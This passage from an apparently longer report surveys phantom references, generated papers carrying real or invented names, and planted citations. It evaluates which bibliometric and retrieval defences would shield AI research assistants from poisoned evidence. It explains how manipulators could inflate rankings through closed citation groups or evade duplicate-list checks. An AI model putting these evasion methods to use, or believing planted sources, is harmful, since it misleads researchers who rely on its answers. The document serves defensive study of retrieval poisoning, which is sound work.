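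A nonexistent paper can collect many citations even when no language model is involved. Elsevier's instructions to authors once included a sample reference to "The art of writing a scientific article", supposedly by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton. Neither the article nor the journal it named existed, but Web of Science showed nearly 400 articles citing it, according to Harzing's *The mystery of the phantom reference*.

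Retraction Watch's *The "phantom reference"* (2017) reports that nearly 90% of the citations to the phantom reference, or about 360, came from conference papers. Nearly two-thirds of those, perhaps 230, appeared in Elsevier's Procedia series. The most likely explanation is that authors wrote their papers in a template and forgot to delete the example reference.

The count kept growing after Harzing exposed the mistake. *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) found more than 500 citations in Web of Science, and a blog at Rutgers (2020) recorded 1,180 in Google Scholar on 11 November 2020. Web of Science selects its sources carefully, but those sources can still contain false references.

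Nobody gained from these citations, because the authors were invented too. If Elsevier had named a real researcher in the example, that person's Google Scholar citation count could have risen by 1,180, nearly three times what Delgado López-Cózar gained from the Granada experiment. The researcher's h-index could have risen by at most one, since all the citations went to a single article.

Language models can create similar cases by inventing the same article repeatedly. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026), the education researcher Ben Williamson describes a manuscript that cited "Education governance and datafication", an article he had never written. When he searched for it, he found a second version with a different author list and journal, and he traced further citations through Google Scholar. A study of the same reference, summarised in Digital Humanities Now's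 *Editors' Choice*, concluded that models combine real authors, journals, dates and keywords in predictable ways. Authors who ask similar questions could therefore independently receive the same false reference.

Once papers that cite a phantom reference are indexed, the phantom can get its own entry and citation count, as the fictional scientist's nonexistent papers did in Google Scholar. Information Matters points out that a researcher who looks up the title may then take the entry as proof that the article exists. An AI tool that checks references against Google Scholar could make the same mistake. The Lancet audit and GhostCite both used Google Scholar for verification, so they may have accepted some phantoms as real if those were cited often enough to have an entry.

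Phantom references probably affect rankings less, because they have no text for an assistant to retrieve. The greater risk is that an assistant or its user repeats such a reference and adds another citation.

### Invented authors

Generated papers were already in Google Scholar before anyone had counted phantom references on this scale. In *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, Haider, Söderström and colleagues (2024) searched for phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "as of my last knowledge update". They found 139 papers whose authors appeared to have used ChatGPT without saying so, most of them in journals outside the major indexes. The search could find only papers that still contained such a phrase, so the true number must have been higher.

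In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked several language models to invent researchers and other characters to see which names they used. When asked for one expert, Claude Sonnet 4 used the name Elena Vasquez in about two-thirds of its answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used Aris Thorne in 93%. The two newest Claude models in the test used Elena Vasquez in only 6% and 10%. When asked for two experts, Claude Sonnet 4 often paired Elena Vasquez with Marcus Chen.

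Real people have these names too, so a name alone isn't proof that an author was invented. Brzozowski and Chung looked for other evidence, such as whether anyone with that name worked in the stated field at the stated institution. On ResearchGate, the number of pages that combined the suspicious surnames rose to 62 a month by April 2026, while the number with comparable ordinary surnames stayed between 2 and 11.

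The largest group of fakes was on Zenodo, a repository where anyone with a free account can upload a paper and get a DOI, the permanent identifier that most journal articles have. Brzozowski and Chung searched it for two nonexistent journals and found 1,655 records with publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but 99% of the records were registered in March and April 2026. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, although the search had not included her name.

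The false dates show that somebody meant to deceive, but not who the target was. The two journals also have websites with fake identifiers, so the uploader may have wanted to make the journals look genuine. There is no evidence that the target was AI research assistants.

The effect on those assistants was also limited at first. As of May 2026, Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the 1,655 records, and the real papers they cited had not gained citations from them. Other indexes could still collect the records from the DOI registry. Semantic Scholar had, however, indexed two papers by Elara Voss, a name that GPT models often generate.

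Brzozowski told Maiberg (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, that models trained on text full of invented names may start using the same ones, which would make it harder to tell which model wrote a paper.

### Real researchers' names on generated papers

Some journals use the names of real researchers instead. In November 2026, Times Higher Education reported that Google Scholar had alerted Alan Said, a computer scientist at the University of Gothenburg, to a new paper on AI and sustainable development that carried his name but that he had not written. 机器之心's *恶劣骗局！AI垃圾论文乱加大佬作者* (2026), a Chinese account of the report, says that after he complained, the journal replaced his name with another person's and, two days later, with a third person's.

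The reporters linked the paper to three journals with the same chief editor. The journals' websites were all registered in 2026 but displayed back issues from earlier years. Papers the reporters investigated carried the names of Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li and other leading AI researchers. Jure Leskovec of Stanford confirmed that he had neither written the paper under his name nor known about it.

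The journals charge authors to publish, and the report suggests that they put famous names on generated papers to attract paying customers, such as doctoral students. Once Google Scholar indexes these papers, they can appear in search results and on the researchers' profiles. Christopher Manning, another Stanford professor whose name the journals used, asked Google Scholar not to index them.

Fabricated papers can also gain citations. In 2023, the software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis found an AI-generated paper under his name in a journal, and it received three citations within months. He later examined 53 of the journal's articles, choosing those with the fewest in-text citations, and judged at least 48 to be AI-generated. Because he chose the most suspicious articles, the proportion doesn't apply to the whole journal.

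If an index attributed a generated paper to Hinton, an AI research assistant that looked up the author's h-index would see Hinton's, even though the paper itself had no citations. The assistant might then trust the paper more than one by Elena Vasquez.

### Separating accidents from planting

All this makes a phantom reference much weaker evidence of deliberate planting than it used to be. Suppose that one paper in 100,000 is a planted document with a phantom reference. About 35 other papers in the same 100,000 would also contain a phantom reference at the 2023 rate, and about 361 would at the early 2026 rate.

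Publishers face the same difficulty when deciding what to do about an author. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at PLOS, told Retraction Watch that research misconduct requires intent and that institutions, not journals, must judge it. Former medical editors Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara wanted journals to retract any paper with a fabricated reference. Topaz preferred a correction if the reference did not affect the main findings. An index could stop counting a false reference without settling this dispute, since the reference distorts the count whether the author was careless or dishonest.

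Checking whether references exist would not have exposed the Granada documents, however, because they cited real publications.

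## Which bibliometric defences protect AI research assistants

Bibliometricians have several methods for dealing with false citations besides checking that references exist. They designed most of these methods to evaluate researchers and journals, not to rank search results, but the published figures from the cases still show which citations each method would have removed.

### Removing self-citations

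The simplest defence is to ignore citations between papers that share an author. This would remove the fictional scientist's 380 citations and nearly all of Ike Antkare's. It would not remove any of the citations from the invented Marco Alberto Pantani-Contador at Granada, or any of Larry the cat's, which came from papers under other names.

A stricter rule could also ignore citations from an author's past co-authors. That might have caught the Granada pilot document, in which Robinson-García cited a colleague. It would still count citations from Pantani-Contador, who had no co-authors, and it would discard many legitimate citations, because co-authors often study the same problems.

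Ibrahim and colleagues found an extreme case that either rule could miss. A three-page, double-spaced paper had more than 200 references, 167 of them to works by one person, who was not among its authors.

### Counting only citations from curated sources

An index can instead ignore citations from documents outside a list of approved sources. This would have removed the Granada citations, Antkare's, Larry's and the fictional scientist's 380 citations, because they all came from PDFs on open websites.

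Counting only citations from curated sources also works for a single paper. Of the 91 citations to the conference paper that Retraction Watch investigated, four came from papers published by two large computing and engineering societies and nearly all the rest came from preprint servers, so a restricted count would have shown about four.

Curated indexes are an imperfect defence because they include some journals that publish fraudulent papers. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a business called ARDA that guaranteed its customers publication in particular journals. ARDA had listed 188 journals since 2018, and Scopus had indexed 106 of them. One, a journal about HIV/AIDS care, published an article on roasting hazelnuts.

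Scopus removed 13 (33%) of the 39 indexed journals that ARDA listed in 2020, compared with 0.5% of all its active journals. But in May 2021 ARDA dropped a group of the removed journals from its website and listed new ones instead, which Richardson and colleagues call "journal hopping". They estimate that Scopus and Web of Science each remove about a hundred journals a year, a tenth of the number that publish papers from paper mills.

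These figures cover fraudulent papers, not purchased references. But a fraudulent paper in an indexed journal can include purchased references, and a curated index would count them.

### Comparing counts across indexes

A large gap between an author's citation counts in two indexes can reveal citations from unselected sources. Ibrahim and colleagues found that suspicious authors had 96% fewer citations in Scopus than in Google Scholar in their peak year, compared with 43% fewer for similar authors. The table shows the same comparison for the Granada experiment, on the assumption that Scopus would include 57% of each author's genuine citations and none of the planted ones.

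| Author | Google Scholar, with planted citations | Scopus (estimate) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson-García | 29 | 2 | 92% |
| Torres-Salinas | 416 | 129 | 69% |
| Delgado López-Cózar | 1,297 | 491 | 62% |

Only Robinson-García comes close to the suspicious authors. The other two could be mistaken for honest researchers who publish mainly in Spanish, since Scopus probably misses many of those researchers' citations.

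Large gaps between indexes can also have innocent causes. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?*, found that a biodiversity database registers data downloads as documents with reference lists. If an index counted these references, they would account for 99.8% of the citations in 2020 to recent articles in the taxonomy journal *Zootaxa*. The downloads are legitimate, but comparing that index with one that ignores them would make the journal look fraudulent.

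### Checking for sudden rises and strange reference lists

Ibrahim and colleagues searched for authors with at least 200 citations whose annual total had risen tenfold. This filter would probably have missed all three Granada researchers. Robinson-García had too few citations. The other two had been receiving roughly 100 and 40 a year since 2007, so the planted citations would have raised their 2012 totals to only about five times their yearly average.

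Identical reference lists are a better clue. Erdoğan and colleagues found 240 groups of matching lists on ResearchGate, or about 80 per thousand papers. The same test on nearly 35,000 physics papers found 309 groups, or about nine per thousand. Most of the physics groups were small or shared few references, and some only appeared to match because the data left out references to papers outside the collection. A rule that flags only long matching lists should therefore raise few false alarms.

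Such a rule would catch the six Granada documents, which all list the same 129 references, and the 12 papers that cited Larry. It would miss the fictional scientist's papers if each cited the other 19, because each list would leave out its own paper and so differ slightly from the rest. Any two lists would still share 18 references, so software that looks for near matches would find them. A manipulator could evade that software too by adding enough unrelated references.

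Software can also look for references that a document lists but never mentions in its text. Ibrahim and colleagues examined 50 papers that cited the five suspicious authors heavily. In 18 of them, the text didn't mention any of the references to the author in question. The introduction to the first Granada document does not mention any of its references either. But some honest documents, such as those with a list of further reading, would fail this test, and a language model can easily write a sentence that mentions each planted reference.

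Outsiders can hardly run these checks on Google Scholar because it lists the documents that cite a paper but not the references a document contains. Google already extracts those references to count citations, so it could run the checks itself.

### Journal suppression and citation cartels

Clarivate, which owns Web of Science, withholds a journal's impact factor if self-citations or citations from a partner journal distort it. It calls the use of a partner journal "citation stacking". The impact factor is based on citations in one year to a journal's articles from the previous two years.

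*Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks* (Kojaku, Livan and Masuda, 2020) proposed an algorithm called CIDRE to find groups of journals that cite one another unusually often. It estimates how often journals would normally cite one another, given their size and field, and looks for citations well above that level. For each journal, it calculates the shares of outgoing and incoming citations that are excessive. It removes journals for which both shares are below 15%, recalculates, and repeats. The connected journals that remain form suspicious groups. In the original test, CIDRE found 12 of 22 groups that Clarivate had suspended.

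Mohasel Arjomandi ran CIDRE on open citation data and found none of the 15 journal pairs that Clarivate had named between 2018 and 2023. CIDRE missed some because publishers had not made their reference lists public, but others exposed a flaw in the method. In one case, 83% of the *Ukrainian Journal of Physical Optics*'s incoming citations were excessive, most of them from a much larger journal, *Optik*. These made up only 5.7% of *Optik*'s outgoing citations, so CIDRE removed *Optik*, and the group disappeared.

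Lowering the threshold for the citing journal did not help. At 1%, CIDRE combined 3,056 journals into one group. Mohasel Arjomandi had more success by looking only at the journals that received the citations. This method flagged 10 of 28 journals that Clarivate had listed for stacking, five times the rate among journals of similar size. Mohasel Arjomandi cautions that a flag is a reason for experts to look more closely, not proof of misconduct.

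These methods would not have detected the Granada documents, which did not appear in a journal. The documents added 150 citations to articles in *El Profesional de la Información*, but no other journal was involved. Suppressing a journal's impact factor also leaves the citations to individual papers in place, so it does not affect an assistant that ranks papers by those citations.

### Passing retractions on to every tool

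After a paper is retracted, assistants should stop presenting it as sound evidence, and indexes should stop counting its references. Not counting the references matters more for planted citations. Keenious, for example, leaves retracted works out of its index, so their references should drop out of its counts.

Retraction could not have helped with the Granada documents because no journal had published them. Even for journal articles, retraction is slow and incomplete. *Cureus* took 16 months to retract the paper that cited the bixonimania trial. Richardson and colleagues examined 2,213 articles that shared images with other articles, a sign of fabrication, and found that journals had retracted only 34.1%.

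Information about retractions does not always reach every index. *Reassessment of the Agreement in Retraction Indexing Across 4 Multidisciplinary Sources* (Salami, McCumber and Schneider, 2024) compared Crossref, Retraction Watch, Scopus and Web of Science as of April 2023. The sources disagreed on more than a fifth of the 49,924 publications that at least one of them listed as retracted.

Better data on retractions are now available. Crossref has made the Retraction Watch database free to use, and Science Editor (2024) reported that search services had begun to adopt it. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, found that OpenAlex correctly flagged 392 of 397 retracted papers.

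In a 2025 test by MIT Technology Review, Consensus cited 18 retracted papers without a warning. After the company added retraction data from several sources, it cited five in a repeat of the test.

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues asked nine free AI tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025 (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*). None of the three tools made for research, including Consensus, answered all five questions correctly for any paper, while ChatGPT 5 did so for eight. The standard was strict, since the questions included why the paper had been retracted. Some of these tools have probably improved since.

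A language model's memory is a poor substitute for current data. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three offline models on 161 well-known retracted papers. Each model classified more than 80% of them as not retracted.

Language models identify corrected text much more reliably when it is labelled. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of passages from European Union laws. Without labels, the models picked the corrected version 53% of the time, about as often as guessing would. When each version had a date and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models picked it at least 99% of the time. Gracia did not repeat this test with scientific papers, but the result suggests that an assistant should pass a retraction notice to its language model along with the paper's text.

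*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes scoring AI research systems on their use of retracted work. The score is 1 minus the share of supporting citations that refer to retracted papers without a warning. Because retractions are rare, a system that cites broadly might score 0.998 without checking anything. The score is therefore more useful for topics with many retractions.

### Giving some citations less weight

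Fractional counting divides each citation by the number of references in the citing document, so each document contributes one citation in total. The six Granada documents would add 6/129, or about 0.05, to each cited paper's count instead of 6. Delgado López-Cózar's 72 papers would gain about 3.3 citations in total instead of 432.

But genuine citations also count for less. A citation from an article with 40 references counts as 1/40, or 0.025, so the Granada documents would still add the equivalent of about two such citations to each paper.

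Fractional counting would help a manipulator who wants to promote one paper. A planted document with only one reference gives that paper a full citation, as much as 40 genuine articles with 40 references each. Six planted documents would count as much as 240 such articles. An index could prevent this by dividing each citation by at least 40, even if the reference list is shorter.

PageRank, which ranked drugs in the experiment with fake medical abstracts, can also rank papers by treating references as links. Chen, Xie and colleagues used it in *Finding Scientific Gems with Google* to identify physics papers that seemed more important than their modest citation counts suggested. A citation counts for more if the citing document is well cited. Each citation adds d × s/R to the cited paper's score, where s is the citing document's score, R is its number of references, and d is the damping factor,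 a constant between 0 and 1.

An uncited document has the minimum score, u = (1 − d)/N, where N is the number of documents. If d is 0.85 and nobody cites the Granada documents, they add 0.85 × 6/129 × u to each paper's score, which is only about 4% of an uncited document's score.

A closed group does much better. Suppose that 20 generated papers each cite the other 19 and nothing else. Each paper receives a nineteenth of the influence of 19 papers with the same score x as its own, so

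x = u + 0.85x

and x is u/0.15, or about 6.7u. The size of the group makes no difference. If the manipulator wants to promote only one of the 20, the other 19 can cite that paper alone, and it can cite all of them back. Its score is then about 62u.

Lowering the damping factor d reduces these gains. According to *Predicting the popularity of scientific publications by an age-based diffusion model* (2020), researchers usually set d to 0.5 for citation networks. A better solution is to divide the initial influence only among a set of trusted papers, instead of giving every document the same share. For a closed group that no trusted paper cites, directly or through other papers, the equation becomes x = 0.85x, whose only solution is zero.

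| Arrangement | d = 0.85 | d = 0.5 | Trusted starting papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain for each paper cited by the six Granada documents | 0.04u | 0.02u | 0 |
| Each of 20 papers that all cite one another | 6.7u | 2u | 0 |
| One paper promoted by 19 others | 62u | 14u | 0 |

One citation from a trusted paper can break this protection. The *Cureus* paper listed the fake bixonimania trial among its 13 references. If the index had classed *Cureus* as trusted, the trial would have received 0.85/13, or about 6.5%, of the *Cureus* paper's score and could have passed some of that on to the papers it cited. Buying references in a trusted journal would have the same effect.

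PageRank also has drawbacks for honest researchers. *Ranking in evolving complex networks* (2017) notes its strong bias towards old papers. Starting from trusted papers could make this worse, since a new paper gets no score from citations until a trusted paper cites it, directly or through a chain of other papers. *S-index* (2015) objects to dividing a paper's influence equally among its references. Web pages with many links are often link farms, but a scholarly paper with many references may be a careful review.

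### How the defences compare

The table assumes that an index applies each defence on its own and has the necessary data.

| Defence | Data needed | Cases stopped or weakened | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing self-citations | Authors of citing and cited papers | Antkare; fictional scientist's 380 citations | Granada; Larry; purchased citations |
| Counting only curated sources | List of approved sources | Granada; Antkare; Larry; fictional scientist's 380 citations | Citations bought in approved journals |
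| Comparing indexes | Counts from two indexes | Robinson-García; conference paper with 91 citations | Smaller increases; citations in both indexes |
| Flagging sudden rises | Dates of citations | The five suspicious profiles | Probably all three Granada profiles |
| Matching reference lists | Complete reference lists | Granada; Antkare; Larry | Lists with enough variation |
| Finding unmentioned references | Full text | Most of the 50 purchased citations; at least one Granada document | Documents that mention every reference |
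| Detecting journal cartels | Citations between journals | Some journals that exchange citations | Granada and other documents outside journals |
| Passing on retractions | Retraction records in every index | References in retracted papers | Documents that nobody retracts |
| Fractional counting | Length of reference lists | Granada | Documents that cite only the promoted paper |
| PageRank from trusted papers | Citation network and a trusted set | Granada; Antkare; Larry; fictional scientist's 380 citations | Citations bought in trusted journals |

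### Why warnings about authors do not protect a ranking of papers

Many of these defences flag an author or a journal, but a research assistant ranks individual papers. Planted citations that stand out in an author's total can be barely noticeable in any one paper's count.

In the Granada experiment, Delgado López-Cózar and colleagues listed 47 researchers whose work the six fabricated documents cited. For 23 of them, the documents cited only one paper, which gained six citations. The same was true of 36 of the 51 journals. Measures such as the c²-index flag documents that cite an author many times, so they would not detect these small gains. But six citations could move a little-cited paper above an equally relevant one in a ranking.

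Even when a warning about an author is correct, the assistant still has to decide how to respond. If it lowered the rank of all the author's papers, it would also penalise co-authors who knew nothing about the scheme. A rival could also get an innocent researcher penalised by planting citations to that researcher's work. If the assistant did nothing, the planted citations would still influence its rankings.

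Journal warnings also don't show which citations to remove. In the journal pairs that Mohasel Arjomandi flagged, each citing paper typically cited the other journal about twice, compared with 1.3 times in similar pairs. Many papers each cited the journal slightly too often, so no single citation stood out.

Checks on the citing document protect an assistant better. If an index recognised the six Granada documents by their identical reference lists, it could ignore all their references. Every paper they cited would then lose only the six false citations, and nobody would have to decide which authors were guilty. These checks require the reference lists and often the full texts, which the assistant's maker usually lacks, so the index has to run the checks or supply the data.

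### What curation costs

Counting only citations from curated sources would stop more of the cases than most other defences, but it would also discard much honest scholarship. Web of Science included only 27% of the humanities citations in the 2018 comparison of indexes. A historian who writes mainly books, and is cited mainly in other books, could look almost uncited.

Work in languages other than English is at a similar disadvantage. Keenious boosts publications in the language of the user's query, because English-language work dominates citation counts and would otherwise fill most of the results. New research is also at a disadvantage, because a preprint can influence other preprints for months before a selected journal publishes any of them.

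Despite their criticism of Google Scholar, Delgado López-Cózar and colleagues acknowledged that researchers in the humanities and social sciences saw its citation tools as a solution to their long neglect by traditional databases. Delgado López-Cózar's group published much of its own work in Spanish journals.

An assistant can avoid some of the harm by searching broadly but counting citations only from selected sources. A Spanish thesis could then appear in the results, but the works it cites would still be at a disadvantage because its citations would not raise their rank. Comparing papers only with others in the same field and language would reduce this disadvantage, as would giving citations little weight.

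A more drastic defence is to restrict the search to a curated collection. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes a trade-off between such a collection, whose sources a service can trust but which can't answer every question, and the open web, which covers almost everything but varies in quality. A curated collection probably contains enough evidence to answer a question about a well-studied drug, but it may contain none about a local dialect or a month-old discovery.

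### When the planted text itself is believed

None of the methods that correct citation counts would have stopped chatbots from describing bixonimania as real, because the blog posts about it did not need scholarly citations.

Claim-level checking splits an answer into separate claims and tests each one against evidence. The most common version checks whether the cited source supports the claim, which is not always the case. In a benchmark cited by Rao and colleagues, the source did so in 78% of cases for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites another study with a range of 40% to 80%.

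*ScientistOne* (2026) describes an automated research system that uses a language model to check whether the abstract of a cited work supports the statement citing it. A claim that accurately reports a planted document would pass this check, as it would pass OpenScholar's final check. Checking the full text would have a better chance of catching the bixonimania preprints, because their plainest admissions of fabrication were not in the abstracts.

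Full texts are harder to obtain and search. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, 2026) tested a program that checks the references in manuscripts for peer reviewers. The program found free full texts for 57.6% of the references. It located the relevant evidence in 98% of cases when searching abstracts, but only 68% when searching complete papers. In a test on eight manuscripts, 71% of its verdicts were correct.

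*DeepFact* (2026) presents a program that looks beyond the cited source for evidence on each claim in a research report. It correctly classified 83.4% of claims as supported or unsupported, compared with 69.1% for the best earlier research agent and 58.5% for the best conventional fact-checking program. At 83.4% accuracy, it would still misjudge about seven claims in a report with 40.

The program treats inconclusive evidence as a lack of support. This helps against an invented disease that only one source describes, but it helps less against several planted sources that agree, such as the Fudan researchers' posts about the Cactus Gravity Protocol on nine sites.

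Rasheed and colleagues propose that research agents record which passage supports each claim and show where sources conflict. They would measure how many claims have such a record, whether the evidence is sound, whether contradictions appear in the report, and how much work it takes a reader to check. The defence is untested, but it could help most when genuine evidence contradicts the planted text, as with altered copies of real datasets.

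### Auditing the sources

A source audit examines where the evidence comes from and who could have put it there. Liu and colleagues describe a "citation–governance gap", in which an AI search platform relies on a website but another company decides who may post on it. To look for such gaps, the AI platform can list the sites it cites most often and try to open an account and publish on each, as the Fudan team did. This would identify the sites where outsiders can publish, but not which posts are false.

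The assistant can give less weight to sources where anyone can publish. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiplied each document's relevance score by a reliability score for its type of source. In a collection of 120 health documents, the average number of suitable documents among the top five results rose from 2.4 to 3.6.

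The test was small, and the program could recognise unreliable sources from their labels. It might have given a high reliability score to a planted document on a university website or a false claim in a peer-reviewed journal. The strongest evidence for audits is still the experiment with altered datasets, in which an audit prevented most of the manipulator's successes. However, the agents in that experiment had genuine data for comparison.

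Lowering a source's score also does little when no more reliable source covers the topic. Suppose the assistant multiplies each source's relevance score by a reliability score, which is 0.2 for blog posts and 1 for journal articles. A blog post about bixonimania with a relevance score of 0.9 drops to 0.18, but it remains the top result if no journal article mentions the disease. The assistant would also need a minimum score. If no source reached it, the assistant would tell the user that it had found only blog posts and could not confirm that the disease exists.
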